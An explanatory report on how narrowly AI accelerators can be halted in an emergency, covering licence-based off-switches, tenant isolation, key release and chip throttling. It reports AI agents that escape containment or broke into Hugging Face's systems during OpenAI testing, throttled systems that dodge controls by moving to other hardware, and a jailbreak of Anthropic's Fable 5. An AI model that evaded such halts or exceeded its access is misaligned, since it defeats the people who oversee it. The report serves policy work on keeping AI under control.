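# How Narrowly AI Accelerators Can Be Halted in an Emergency, and What a Broad Halt Would Cost

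## What an emergency halt can be aimed at

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Large AI models run almost entirely on such chips, so one way to stop a dangerous AI system is to stop the accelerators it runs on. Someone could end the job, switch off a server or cut the power to a building. Some proposals would make the chip itself stop working when an authority withholds permission. Legislators and journalists tend to call all of these "kill switches", though they differ greatly in what else they stop. Data centres share their accelerators among many customers, so one that runs a dangerous system may also be analysing a hospital's scans.

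If there is good reason to believe that a dangerous AI system is running on some of the accelerators in a large data centre, but nobody is sure which ones, the official ordering a halt has to decide how much to shut down.

### One imagined cloud site

Suppose that a cloud company, the operator, has a building with 8,000 accelerators. They sit in 1,000 servers, eight to a server, and fast network links join the servers into four clusters of 2,000 accelerators, each of which can work on a single job. The company has ten such buildings in several countries. Together their 80,000 accelerators make up its fleet. (People also use "fleet" for all the chips that one manufacturer has sold, or that one authority licenses, whoever owns them.)

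The company rents most of this capacity to customers called tenants, who share hardware with one another. One AI developer has taken the whole first cluster to train a new model. Another runs a chatbot, mostly on the second cluster. A hospital group, a bank and a university chemistry laboratory rent smaller amounts wherever there is room. Each job or service is called a workload, and a tenant may have dozens.

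Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The accelerators in a training run constantly exchange results, so halting a few servers normally interrupts the whole run until the developer restarts it from a saved copy. A chatbot runs as a number of replicas, which are identical copies of the model on separate servers. Any replica can take the next request, so halting a few replicas slows the chatbot without stopping it.

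Halting a training run does little if the dangerous model already exists. For this reason, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. Inference is harder to locate because serving a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

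### The possible scopes, and who can act at each

| Scope | At the imagined site | Who can stop it today |
|---|---|---|
| Partition of a chip | As little as a seventh of one accelerator | The operator, or the tenant for its own work |
| Chip | One accelerator | The operator |
| Server | Eight accelerators | The operator |
| Cluster | 2,000 accelerators | The operator, or a tenant that rents all of it |
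| Building | 8,000 accelerators | The operator; from outside, network carriers and the power utility, with less certainty |
| Operator's fleet | 80,000 accelerators in ten buildings | The operator |
| Every chip of one make | Very many accelerators under many owners, including some of these | Nobody |

The smallest scope for a halt is part of a single accelerator, which can be divided because many customers need less than a whole one. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU*, an administrator can split one of the company's recent data-centre chips into as many as seven instances, each with its own memory, cache and compute cores, and an application failure on one instance leaves the others running. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists five generations and variants, from the A100 to the GB200, that its customers can divide this way. An operator can thus stop the work on one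 instance without interrupting the other six. On a GB200 split seven ways, however, each instance has only 23 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a modest model, while a frontier model fills whole chips and often whole servers.

A halt at the next level up, the whole chip, no longer protects other tenants. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object to full-chip shutdown because it also disables the chip for harmless workloads. If seven tenants share an accelerator and one of them prompts a shutdown, the other six lose their work.

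Tenants and workloads do not correspond exactly to the rows of the table. The chatbot's replicas may sit in three clusters, and a single server may hold jobs from both the bank and the laboratory. An operator can instead target the customer, closing one account and ending its jobs wherever they are running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists account suspension among the measures that cloud providers already use widely, along with limiting how many accelerators a customer gets and refusing to deploy a model. Suspending an account affects only that provider's services, so the customer can move to a provider in another jurisdiction, and the measure does not cover chips on a company's own premises.

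The right-hand column does not list the official. Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly. If private firms will not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several jurisdictions and found none in force that covers the servers, the accelerators or the power supply, though pending bills would give officials some powers to order a stop. Export controls let governments restrict who buys advanced chips, but not what the chips do after the sale. For now, the official would probably have to start by telephoning the operator.

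### Narrow and blunt tools at every level

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes both precise and blunt interventions at every level of the technology, hardware and software alike. On the network, an engineer can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or the entire data centre.

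A single piece of software can offer the same range. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) or a company's whole account. An official who has chosen the level of a halt therefore still has to choose how wide it should be.

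The right choice depends on the kind of incident. In the CSET guide's examples, a criminal who misuses a commercial model is a fairly contained problem, and the provider might need only to block an address, restrict access to the model or disconnect some chips. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without its deployer noticing may require several firms to coordinate several broader measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that whoever issues the order look for the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will end the incident, and settle in advance how to verify that it has worked.

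Halting accelerators, however narrowly or broadly, also cannot fully stop an AI agent. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that passes the model's instructions to email accounts, databases and payment systems, and the two often run on different firms' machines. As Perez points out, shutting down the model's servers leaves that program running with the instructions it has already received. Nor does a halt reverse payments already sent.

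### Stopping too little and stopping too much

An emergency halt can stop too little or too much. Perez illustrates both failures with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, an escalator at a station in the Boston area trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the button; he died ten days later. Anyone can also press the button without cause, and the sudden stop can injure people.

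A single emergency order in a data centre can stop too much and too little at once. An official could shut down a hospital's workload and still leave a third of the dangerous system running. A bystander who can stop an escalator can make only one of these errors at a time, because the whole escalator either runs or stops.

Two metrics distinguish the errors. Coverage is the share of the dangerous workload that a halt stops. Collateral damage is the harm it does to people and services with no part in the emergency. Suppose the dangerous system at the imagined site is a model running as 50 replicas, each on its own eight-accelerator server. Investigators have identified 30 of them. Unknown to the official, ten more are in the same cluster, eight are elsewhere in the building, and two are in another of the company's buildings.

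| What the operator halts | Dangerous replicas stopped | Coverage | Other accelerators stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 identified servers | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| The cluster | 40 | 80% | 1,680 |
| The building | 48 | 96% | 7,616 |
| The fleet | 50 | 100% | 79,600 |

Both columns rise together, but at very different rates. Going from the identified servers to the cluster costs 168 other accelerators for each extra replica stopped. Going from the cluster to the building costs 742, and from the building to the fleet almost 36,000. (Counting accelerators is a crude way to measure harm, since eight chips reading emergency scans matter more than eight sitting idle.)

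Widening a halt usually raises both its coverage and the harm to others, but not always. If the dangerous tenant had rented the whole cluster, the halt could have been widened from a few servers to the cluster, raising coverage without affecting anyone else. And if all 50 replicas had been in one cluster, shutting down the rest of the building would have harmed others without stopping any more replicas.

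A halt with 96 per cent coverage leaves two replicas running, and they can still answer requests, though fewer than before. If the danger lies in what the model can do rather than in how much of it is running, the emergency continues. For a training run, the coverage figure can understate the effect of a halt, because halting a tenth of the servers may interrupt the entire job.

An order with a narrow target can produce a broad halt. In June 2026, the US government directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Perez explains that the company had no means of sorting its users by nationality. The halt therefore covered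 all the foreign nationals it was aimed at, but also every American customer of the two models. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order halted services rather than hardware, but an operator that cannot tell one tenant's chips from another's would be in much the same position.

### What exists now

Operators can already act at every scope in the first table except the last. That one, a remote halt built into the chip, is still a proposal, and would let a manufacturer or regulator halt accelerators in other people's buildings. Ansari graded twenty hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use and rated suspension by cloud providers as deployable today. Ansari rated off-switches embedded in chips, and remote disablement through expiring licences, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. A year earlier, Barnett and colleagues had similarly rated restrictions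 applied at the data centre as highly ready and those that rely on special hardware features as low in readiness.

Newer work has not changed this. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani proposed slowing a chip by restricting its cache and memory instead of switching it off. This cut performance by up to 80 per cent, but only in a software simulation of an Nvidia A100. In September the journalist Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reported a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. This too is only an idea. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is close to impossible.

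In practice, companies have made progress by using their existing controls faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI has since overhauled its procedure and now requires the staff on duty to pause an agent's activity when monitoring flags it, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases.

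Chip-level halts will take longer to become available, even if governments decide they want them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop the necessary features, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

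## Halting individual chips by withholding licences

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to keep working. If every accelerator needed one, an authority could halt a chip by declining to renew its licence, regardless of who owned the chip or where it was.

The idea began as a way to enforce export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on each data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its owner periodically obtained a new licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator, who could withhold it if the chip had been smuggled. Intel provides a commercial precedent by selling licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

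Three months after the CNAS report, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a version that manufacturers could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software. Each licence would let one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allowed 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie thought existing chips could support the scheme within a year.

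According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), current hardware has no licensing mechanism that could be used to halt individual chips, and many of the chips already in use lack the firmware needed to add one. Introducing it through new hardware would take longer. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that accelerators with built-in controls would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because many states would not accept that someone else could switch off their chips. Work on the hardware continues, however, and Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos for the architecture of an off-switch.

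### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the licence check out of the firmware and into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would sit among the ordinary logic of an accelerator. Each would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and each would go through the same cycle independently:

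1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
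5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance of a repeat at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. (A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would get through that many in five years.)

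The circuitry for checking signatures takes up most of a block's area. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, whereas one published random-number generator needs only 70. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the chip. Petrie expects more difficulty in fitting thousands of extra circuits into the layout and getting the chip's designers to help. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work without anyone ordering a halt.

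The whole accelerator would in effect halt once its first blocks exhausted their allowance, because the overall computation goes wrong if any part of the chip fails.

### Why the licence has to expire

Petrie calls the design a deadman's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressed. It has no "off" command because no signal can reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in unknown places.

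Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their proposal, flexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work and can enforce rules, including a requirement for an operating licence. They argue that expiry is the only reliable basis for a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block an instruction to stop. If the owner blocked a new licence, the chip would halt when its current one expired.

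Expiry also means that an authority can halt chips by doing nothing, which matters if several governments share the power to license. Petrie and colleagues consider two rules: a licence from any one government is enough, or all or most of them must sign. The chips halt under the first rule only if every government withholds its licence. If all must sign, any one government can halt the chips by refusing or by failing to sign in time.

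The drawback is that a refusal affects the chip in the same way as a broken connection, since no licence arrives in either case. A chip that can always keep working through a three-day outage can therefore also work for at least three days after an authority refuses it a licence.

### How quickly a refused chip stops

Suppose a million chips each hold a licence for 24 hours of work at full load, and the authority wants to stop 20,000 of them. It refuses to renew those chips' licences and keeps renewing the other 980,000. The refused chips stop after 12 hours on average and 24 at most, assuming that expiry times are evenly spread and that every chip runs at full load and renews only when its allowance runs out.

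One-hour licences would cut the average to 30 minutes. But a licensing outage of more than an hour would then halt all million chips.

| Licence length | Average time until a refused chip stops | Longest time | Chips that a six-hour licensing outage would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1,000,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 250,000 |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 3 days | About 83,000 |
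| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 8,300 |

With 24-hour licences, a six-hour outage would stop more than twelve times as many chips as the authority had meant to halt.

Petrie advises making licences last long enough, for example days, to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying a storage device. With three-day licences, a chip refused renewal would keep working for another day and a half on average. That delay is tolerable if the chip has been stolen, but slow if it is running an AI system that is breaking into other companies' computers. Of the licences in the table, only the one-hour kind comes close to the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff now have to rule out a false alarm. Mark Nitzberg suggests a message from the authorities every minute, which amounts to a one-minute licence. It would stop a refused chip almost at once, but a network fault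 of just over a minute would stop all the other chips too.

Operators would probably renew early to protect themselves against outages. If each chip renewed its 24-hour licence with six hours left, a six-hour outage would not stop any chips. But a chip that was refused renewal would then keep running for between 6 and 30 hours, or 18 on average. Renewing early would therefore delay every deliberate halt by six hours.

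These averages are for single chips, and work that needs many chips at once would fail sooner. A chatbot replica on an eight-accelerator server would lose its first chip after 2 hours 40 minutes on average, if the eight 24-hour licences expired independently. If all 20,000 refused chips were working on one training run, a chip would drop out about every four seconds, and the developer could hardly keep the run going. For the same reason, the largest legitimate jobs would fail first in an accidental outage. Renewing the licences for all the chips in a server together would help smaller jobs.

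Short licences also make more work for the authority. In Petrie's design each block needs its own licence, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion licences at every renewal. The authority would have to sign about 116,000 licences a second if they lasted a day, or 2.8 million a second if they lasted an hour, unless one signature could cover many blocks. O'Gara and colleagues list as open research questions how much work a licence should allow and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

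Some laboratories and companies keep their clusters off the internet for security, which makes frequent licence renewal awkward. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that lets licences in and nothing out. This would suit licences that the authority can issue unprompted, but with the embedded off-switch, random numbers must be sent out before a licence can be issued. The numbers total only about 10 kilobytes, but Petrie concedes that operators may worry about what else could be sent out with them.

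An authority might issue long licences in quiet times and short ones when it was worried. Petrie and colleagues propose a similarly adjustable interval for compulsory firmware updates, giving three months as an example. Switching to shorter licences would not take effect immediately, because chips that already held three-day licences could take three days or more to use them up.

### Idle chips and restarts

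A "24-hour licence" in Petrie's 2025 design allows a set number of operations, not 24 hours of elapsed time. A chip that was busy a quarter of the time would take four days to use it up. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so an accelerator refused a new licence could stand unused for a month and then do several more hours of work. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could save up usage this way when a chip counts clock cycles, and suggest requiring usage reports. A secure clock on the chip would instead end the licence on schedule, even if some of the allowance was unused.

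Restarting a chip resets its allowance to zero, so a cooperative operator can quickly halt chips that have been refused licences by restarting them. However, an ordinary power cut would also reset every accelerator in the building, and none could run again without new licences. Old licences would not work, because each block would have generated a new random number. Even after its electricity came back, a hospital could not use its accelerators until the licensing service issued new licences.

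Petrie's earlier firmware design tolerated restarts better. A restart erased the rest of the current licence, but the chip could store several more and move on to the next. Each spare licence delays a halt, so an owner with three unused one-week licences could keep a chip working for at least three weeks after being refused more. Petrie left the regulator to choose a number of spare licences that would save owners trouble and still allow an emergency halt.

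Memory also limited how short the firmware licences could be. The chip had to record each used licence permanently, and Petrie guessed that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one of 100 bits, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days.

### What a refusal can single out

The authority can stop a single chip by refusing to renew its licence, if investigators know which chip to list and the authority can tell which chip each request comes from. The firmware licences carried a device number. The random number in the main 2025 design contains no information about the chip that generated it, so a request would have to identify the chip another way. One of Petrie's variants builds the number from a permanent identifier for each block. To stop all of one company's chips, the authority would also need a record of who owns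 which chips. CNAS likewise expected on-chip controls to depend on ownership tracking.

Petrie suggests different signing keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. An authority could also use these keys to halt a single batch, by no longer signing licences with that batch's key. But chips from the same batch aren't necessarily used together, and a manufacturer might have sold them to a dozen different customers.

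Separate keys would also limit the damage from accidents. If someone destroyed every copy of a key that served the whole fleet, no chip could renew its licence, and each would stop permanently when its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

A plain licence does not identify whose work a chip is doing. At the imagined cloud site, the 30 servers known to host the dangerous model contain 240 accelerators, and the authority could refuse licences to exactly those. But the dangerous replicas might resume, because data-centre software commonly restarts a failed job on another server, where the accelerators would still have valid licences. The operator would have to block the job from restarting, and an operator willing to do that could have ended the job without any licensing scheme.

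Withholding licences is therefore most useful against an owner who will not cooperate, and most precise when that owner uses the chips only for the dangerous system.

In 2024 Petrie judged that firmware licensing would probably be easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licensed chip does not have to distinguish one type of work from another.

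### Licences for particular models

At the end of the 2025 paper, Petrie proposes licences that would let a chip run only specific model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define a model) or only approved workloads. An authority could then stop one dangerous model on every licensed chip without interrupting computing at the hospital or the bank. Petrie suggests this as future work and gives no design.

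Approval of individual jobs exists on a small scale. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate between a processor and an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The job specifies where in memory to find the input and the weights, how large the matrices are and where to put the result. The gate starts the accelerator only if the whole job is authentic and its number is higher than any the gate has already accepted. In a test on a language model's work, the gate accepted all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had been changed or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to each start.

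Each of these jobs was a single matrix multiplication, and one pass through the model took 210 of them. A distant regulator could hardly approve a commercial chatbot's work one multiplication at a time. The gate also checks only the address of the weights, so an approved job would run with a different model's weights if they were stored there. El-Hadedy leaves the protection of data in memory to other systems.

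A licence for particular weights would need that missing check and a way to track how the chip then used them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, while a second processor recomputes random samples to confirm the declarations. They estimate that the resulting record would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for one accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators on a single job, it would grow by about a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to store, so the devices would have to share the checking. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the language for these declarations and the system for checking them would take about 20 person-years, and tools to translate existing accelerator programs another four. A simpler method would infer the type of work from power use, memory use and network traffic. It would sometimes mistake harmless work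 for the dangerous kind, so a halt that relied on it would also stop some harmless work.

Weight-specific licences would also stop everything the authority had not yet approved. A hospital with a new version of its scan-reading model would need a new licence before using it. A training run changes the weights at every step, so the authority would have to approve the training procedure rather than the weights.

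As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues propose that authorities could sign certain workloads as permanently safe, such as a popular model with specified safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Chips could run these without an operating licence. If the list covered most everyday services, a refusal to renew general licences would mainly affect the development of new systems. However, the permission would be irrevocable, and a model's dangers may become apparent long after its release. If the emergency involved a model on the list, withholding licences would not stop chips from running it.

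Even detailed monitoring on the chip cannot establish who really benefits from a workload, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. An authority would still depend on the operator's own records of its tenants to tell the bank's jobs from the laboratory's.

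## Separating tenants and workloads that share accelerators

A cloud operator can usually stop one tenant's work without interrupting anyone else's, even when several tenants use the same accelerator. How cleanly it can do so depends on how it has divided the chip among them.

### Three ways to divide accelerators among tenants

The simplest arrangement gives each tenant whole chips. The tenant's programs run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, and a program called a hypervisor runs all the virtual machines on a server. With pass-through, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine sole use of an accelerator. The operator stops that tenant by shutting down its virtual machine. The chip stays on, and the operator can rent it to someone else. Suppose a server at the imagined site has six accelerators assigned to the bank and two to the chemistry laboratory. Shutting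 down the laboratory's virtual machine would leave the bank's six chips working.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature separates tenants in hardware by dividing a chip into up to seven instances. According to Nvidia's current guide, each instance has its own route through the memory system, so a tenant whose program overloads its own share of the memory doesn't slow the others.

The hardware keeps the instances apart, but software has to stop the work on them. Administrators create and delete instances through the driver, the program an operating system uses to control the chip. A hypervisor can assign instances to virtual machines. A job scheduler, which decides where each job runs, can also assign them to containers, which are packaged programs that don't need their own virtual machine. Google Cloud can assign each instance to one container, and deleting that container ends the tenant's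 work.

An operator can split an instance further into what NVIDIA calls compute instances. These share their parent instance's memory, so they suit several programs from one tenant better than programs from different tenants. The operator has to set up the partitions before an emergency. NVIDIA explains that turning MIG on requires resetting the chip on an A100, which would end every job running there.

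Tenants can also take turns on a whole chip, each for a few milliseconds. In the simplest form of this time-sharing, the driver switches between programs, and the hardware doesn't reserve memory for each tenant or confine a tenant's faults. The operator can end one program through the operating system or the job scheduler, and the remaining tenants then share its turns. But if a program hangs and only a reset will clear it, every tenant on the chip loses their work. Nvidia's virtual GPUs use a stricter form, in which the hypervisor reserves part of the memory for each virtual machine while the machines take turns computing. The operator stops a tenant by shutting down its virtual machine.

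| Arrangement | What keeps tenants apart | What stops one tenant | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chips | Separate chips | Hypervisor or job scheduler | None |
| MIG instances | Partitions in the hardware | Job scheduler, hypervisor or driver | None |
| Time-sharing | Driver or hypervisor | Operating system, job scheduler or hypervisor | None, unless the chip needs a reset |

The operator has to issue each of these stops as a software command, whereas an expired operating licence would halt the whole chip, whoever was using it.

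### Refusing a workload its keys

After ending a job on one server, the operator also has to keep it from restarting on another. Encryption can do this without anyone having to search for each new copy. If a developer stores a model's weights only in encrypted form, a server cannot run the model without the key.

Attestation-based key release gives a workload its decryption key only after checking its software. When the workload starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and firmware it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The workload sends this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, to a key server, which might belong to the model's developer, the cloud operator or a regulator. The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If it finds a match, it returns the decryption key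 in a form that only that workload can open. Otherwise it withholds the key, and the weights or customer data stay unreadable.

The method relies on confidential computing, hardware protections that prevent even the operator from reading a running program's memory. NVIDIA offers these protections for individual MIG instances on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. In principle, a key server could refuse keys to one tenant on a chip and still supply them to the other six.

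At the imagined site, the key server could stop releasing the key to the dangerous model's weights. The operator could then end the 30 replicas investigators had identified, and none of them could restart in any of the company's ten buildings. The hospital and the bank use different keys, so their workloads would continue uninterrupted. But the 20 replicas investigators had not found would already have the key, and they would keep running until something restarted them.

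The key server could reach those as well by requiring a new attestation every hour, provided that the approved program shuts itself down when the server refuses. This has the same drawback as a one-hour licence, because every workload that depended on the key server would stop if the server failed for longer than an hour.

Withholding decryption keys does not stop someone who has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Fingerprinting a program also does not show what people are using it for, since a chatbot has the same fingerprint whether it is helping a criminal or a chemist.

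### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani, computer engineers at Princeton University, doubt that software can reliably contain a capable AI system. An agent is useful because it can run commands and change files on its host computer, but the software meant to restrain it runs on the same computer. They compare such an agent to an insider who already has the keys. In their July 2026 paper, they therefore look for a control in the chip's circuits, where no program can alter it.

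Critics of a switch that turns off the whole chip object that it would stop harmless work and create a single point of failure. Such a switch also suits only a threat that is both certain and severe, whereas the people deciding whether to use it will often be unsure what an AI system is doing. A control with several settings would let them respond in proportion to their suspicion.

Ma and Forzani chose to slow the chip's memory rather than its arithmetic. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a phase called decode. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches and benefits from keeping that data close by. Decode does little arithmetic per fetch, so any memory delay slows it.

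They propose three controls on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share, and a fourth on the small local memory inside each core. The table gives the loss of speed at the most severe setting, which cuts a resource to an eighth of normal or makes a delay eight times as long.

| Control | How it works | Prefill loses | Decode loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | Lets new data into only 2 of the cache's 16 sections | 80% | 3% |
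| Slower cache | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer cache responses | Limits how often the cache can send data back | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to local memory | Lets a core use 4 memory banks at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% |

None of the four severely slows both phases. Suppose a job normally takes an hour, split evenly between prefill and decode. With the smaller cache alone, prefill would take five times as long and decode hardly any longer, so the job would take about three hours. Adding the slower cache would increase that to about five hours.

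Whoever sets the controls would also need some idea of what the chip is doing. When Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens the chip processed together, the slower cache worked best up to about 512 tokens, and the other controls worked best from about 1,024.

The controls would be cheap to build, because they adapt circuits that chip designers already use for other purposes. The first three would each need roughly 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), on a chip with 54 billion transistors. The fourth would need none. Changing a setting takes a single clock cycle, although the full effect takes longer. Restricting local memory settles within about 5,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache takes about 80,000, because old data stays usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed that is still less than a ten-thousandth of a second. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds,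 which appears to be a slip for microseconds.)

Ma and Forzani also tested the controls on six programs that do not use language models, including scientific calculations, graphics and format conversion. These generally slowed far less than the language model did, except for a physics simulation that also depends heavily on local memory. When Ma and Forzani disabled some of the chip's cores instead, nearly everything slowed together.

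The controls slow some kinds of computation more than others, regardless of which tenant runs them. They slowed three language models by similar amounts, so the bank's harmless language model would presumably be slowed as much as a dangerous one on the same chip. The hospital's scan-reading model might be slowed too, since it also depends on large matrix multiplications. The smaller-cache control applies to the whole chip. Restricting local memory is more promising, because it can slow some cores and leave others at full speed. An operator might be able to apply this restriction to a single MIG instance, which has its own cores.

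Throttling also cannot guarantee that a dangerous system stops. An AI system scanning the internet for vulnerable computers would find fewer each hour at a fifth of its normal speed, which gives defenders time. But if the danger is a single message or command, the system can still send it. Ma and Forzani expect that a throttled AI might switch to a smaller, faster model, and they count this as a success because the smaller model is less capable, but that holds only if the smaller model is too weak to do the harm.

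The system could also make up for lost speed by using more hardware. Five chips running at a fifth of their speed do roughly the work of one at full speed, and a job that moves to an unthrottled chip runs at full speed again. An authority would therefore need to throttle every chip the system could reach, which brings back the problem of coverage.

The order must also reach the chip. Ma and Forzani leave the detection of dangerous behaviour to other researchers. They suggest that the trigger could come from a trusted authority outside the chip, with a cryptographic signature proving it is genuine, and acknowledge that an AI system or a person might try to block it. A signature prevents forgery but does not ensure delivery, and a chip that never receives the order keeps running at full speed. Operating licences avoid this weakness because they expire unless renewed, so blocking messages to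 the chip does not keep it running.

All the measurements of slowing come from the simulated A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Ma and Forzani expect the same pattern on newer chips, though perhaps with a different order among the controls. The length of the text may matter more than the chip. The slower cache has much less effect on attention, the step in which a model looks back over the text so far. Attention took only a small part of the running time in their tests, which went up to 4,096 tokens, but its share grows with the length of the text. AI agents often work with hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the slower cache might hinder them less.

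### Many customers in one batch

Partitions and throttles act on hardware, but most people use AI models hosted by a company, whose software processes many customers' requests together on the same chip. To produce each token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes little longer for a hundred customers than for one. The software therefore groups requests into a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Ma and Forzani used batches of 128 requests when they simulated decode. With continuous batching, now a common method, new requests join the batch as others finish.

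Hardware partitions such as MIG instances can't separate customers whose requests share a batch, because the requests are rows in the same matrix multiplication. If an official halted the accelerator to stop one dangerous request in a batch of 128, the halt would also interrupt 127 harmless ones. The company's software would then probably send all 128 to another replica, so the dangerous request would be delayed by only a few seconds.

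The company has to separate its customers before their requests reach the chip. Each request arrives with a login or an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account. The company can suspend the account, reject its new requests and remove any it already has in the batch, while other customers' requests continue. It can also stop one model for everyone by not routing requests to it. Neither step requires knowing which accelerators are involved.

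Account controls can sort people only by what a company knows about them. A criminal whose account is closed can open another under a different name. If a government orders the company to exclude a group that the company's records do not identify, the company has to exclude more people than the order names, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

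On Thursday evening Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written directive came at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

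The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic already blocked users in countries that the United States regards as adversaries, but a user's location does not reliably indicate nationality. For example, a French engineer working in Ohio has an American address and probably an American employer's account.

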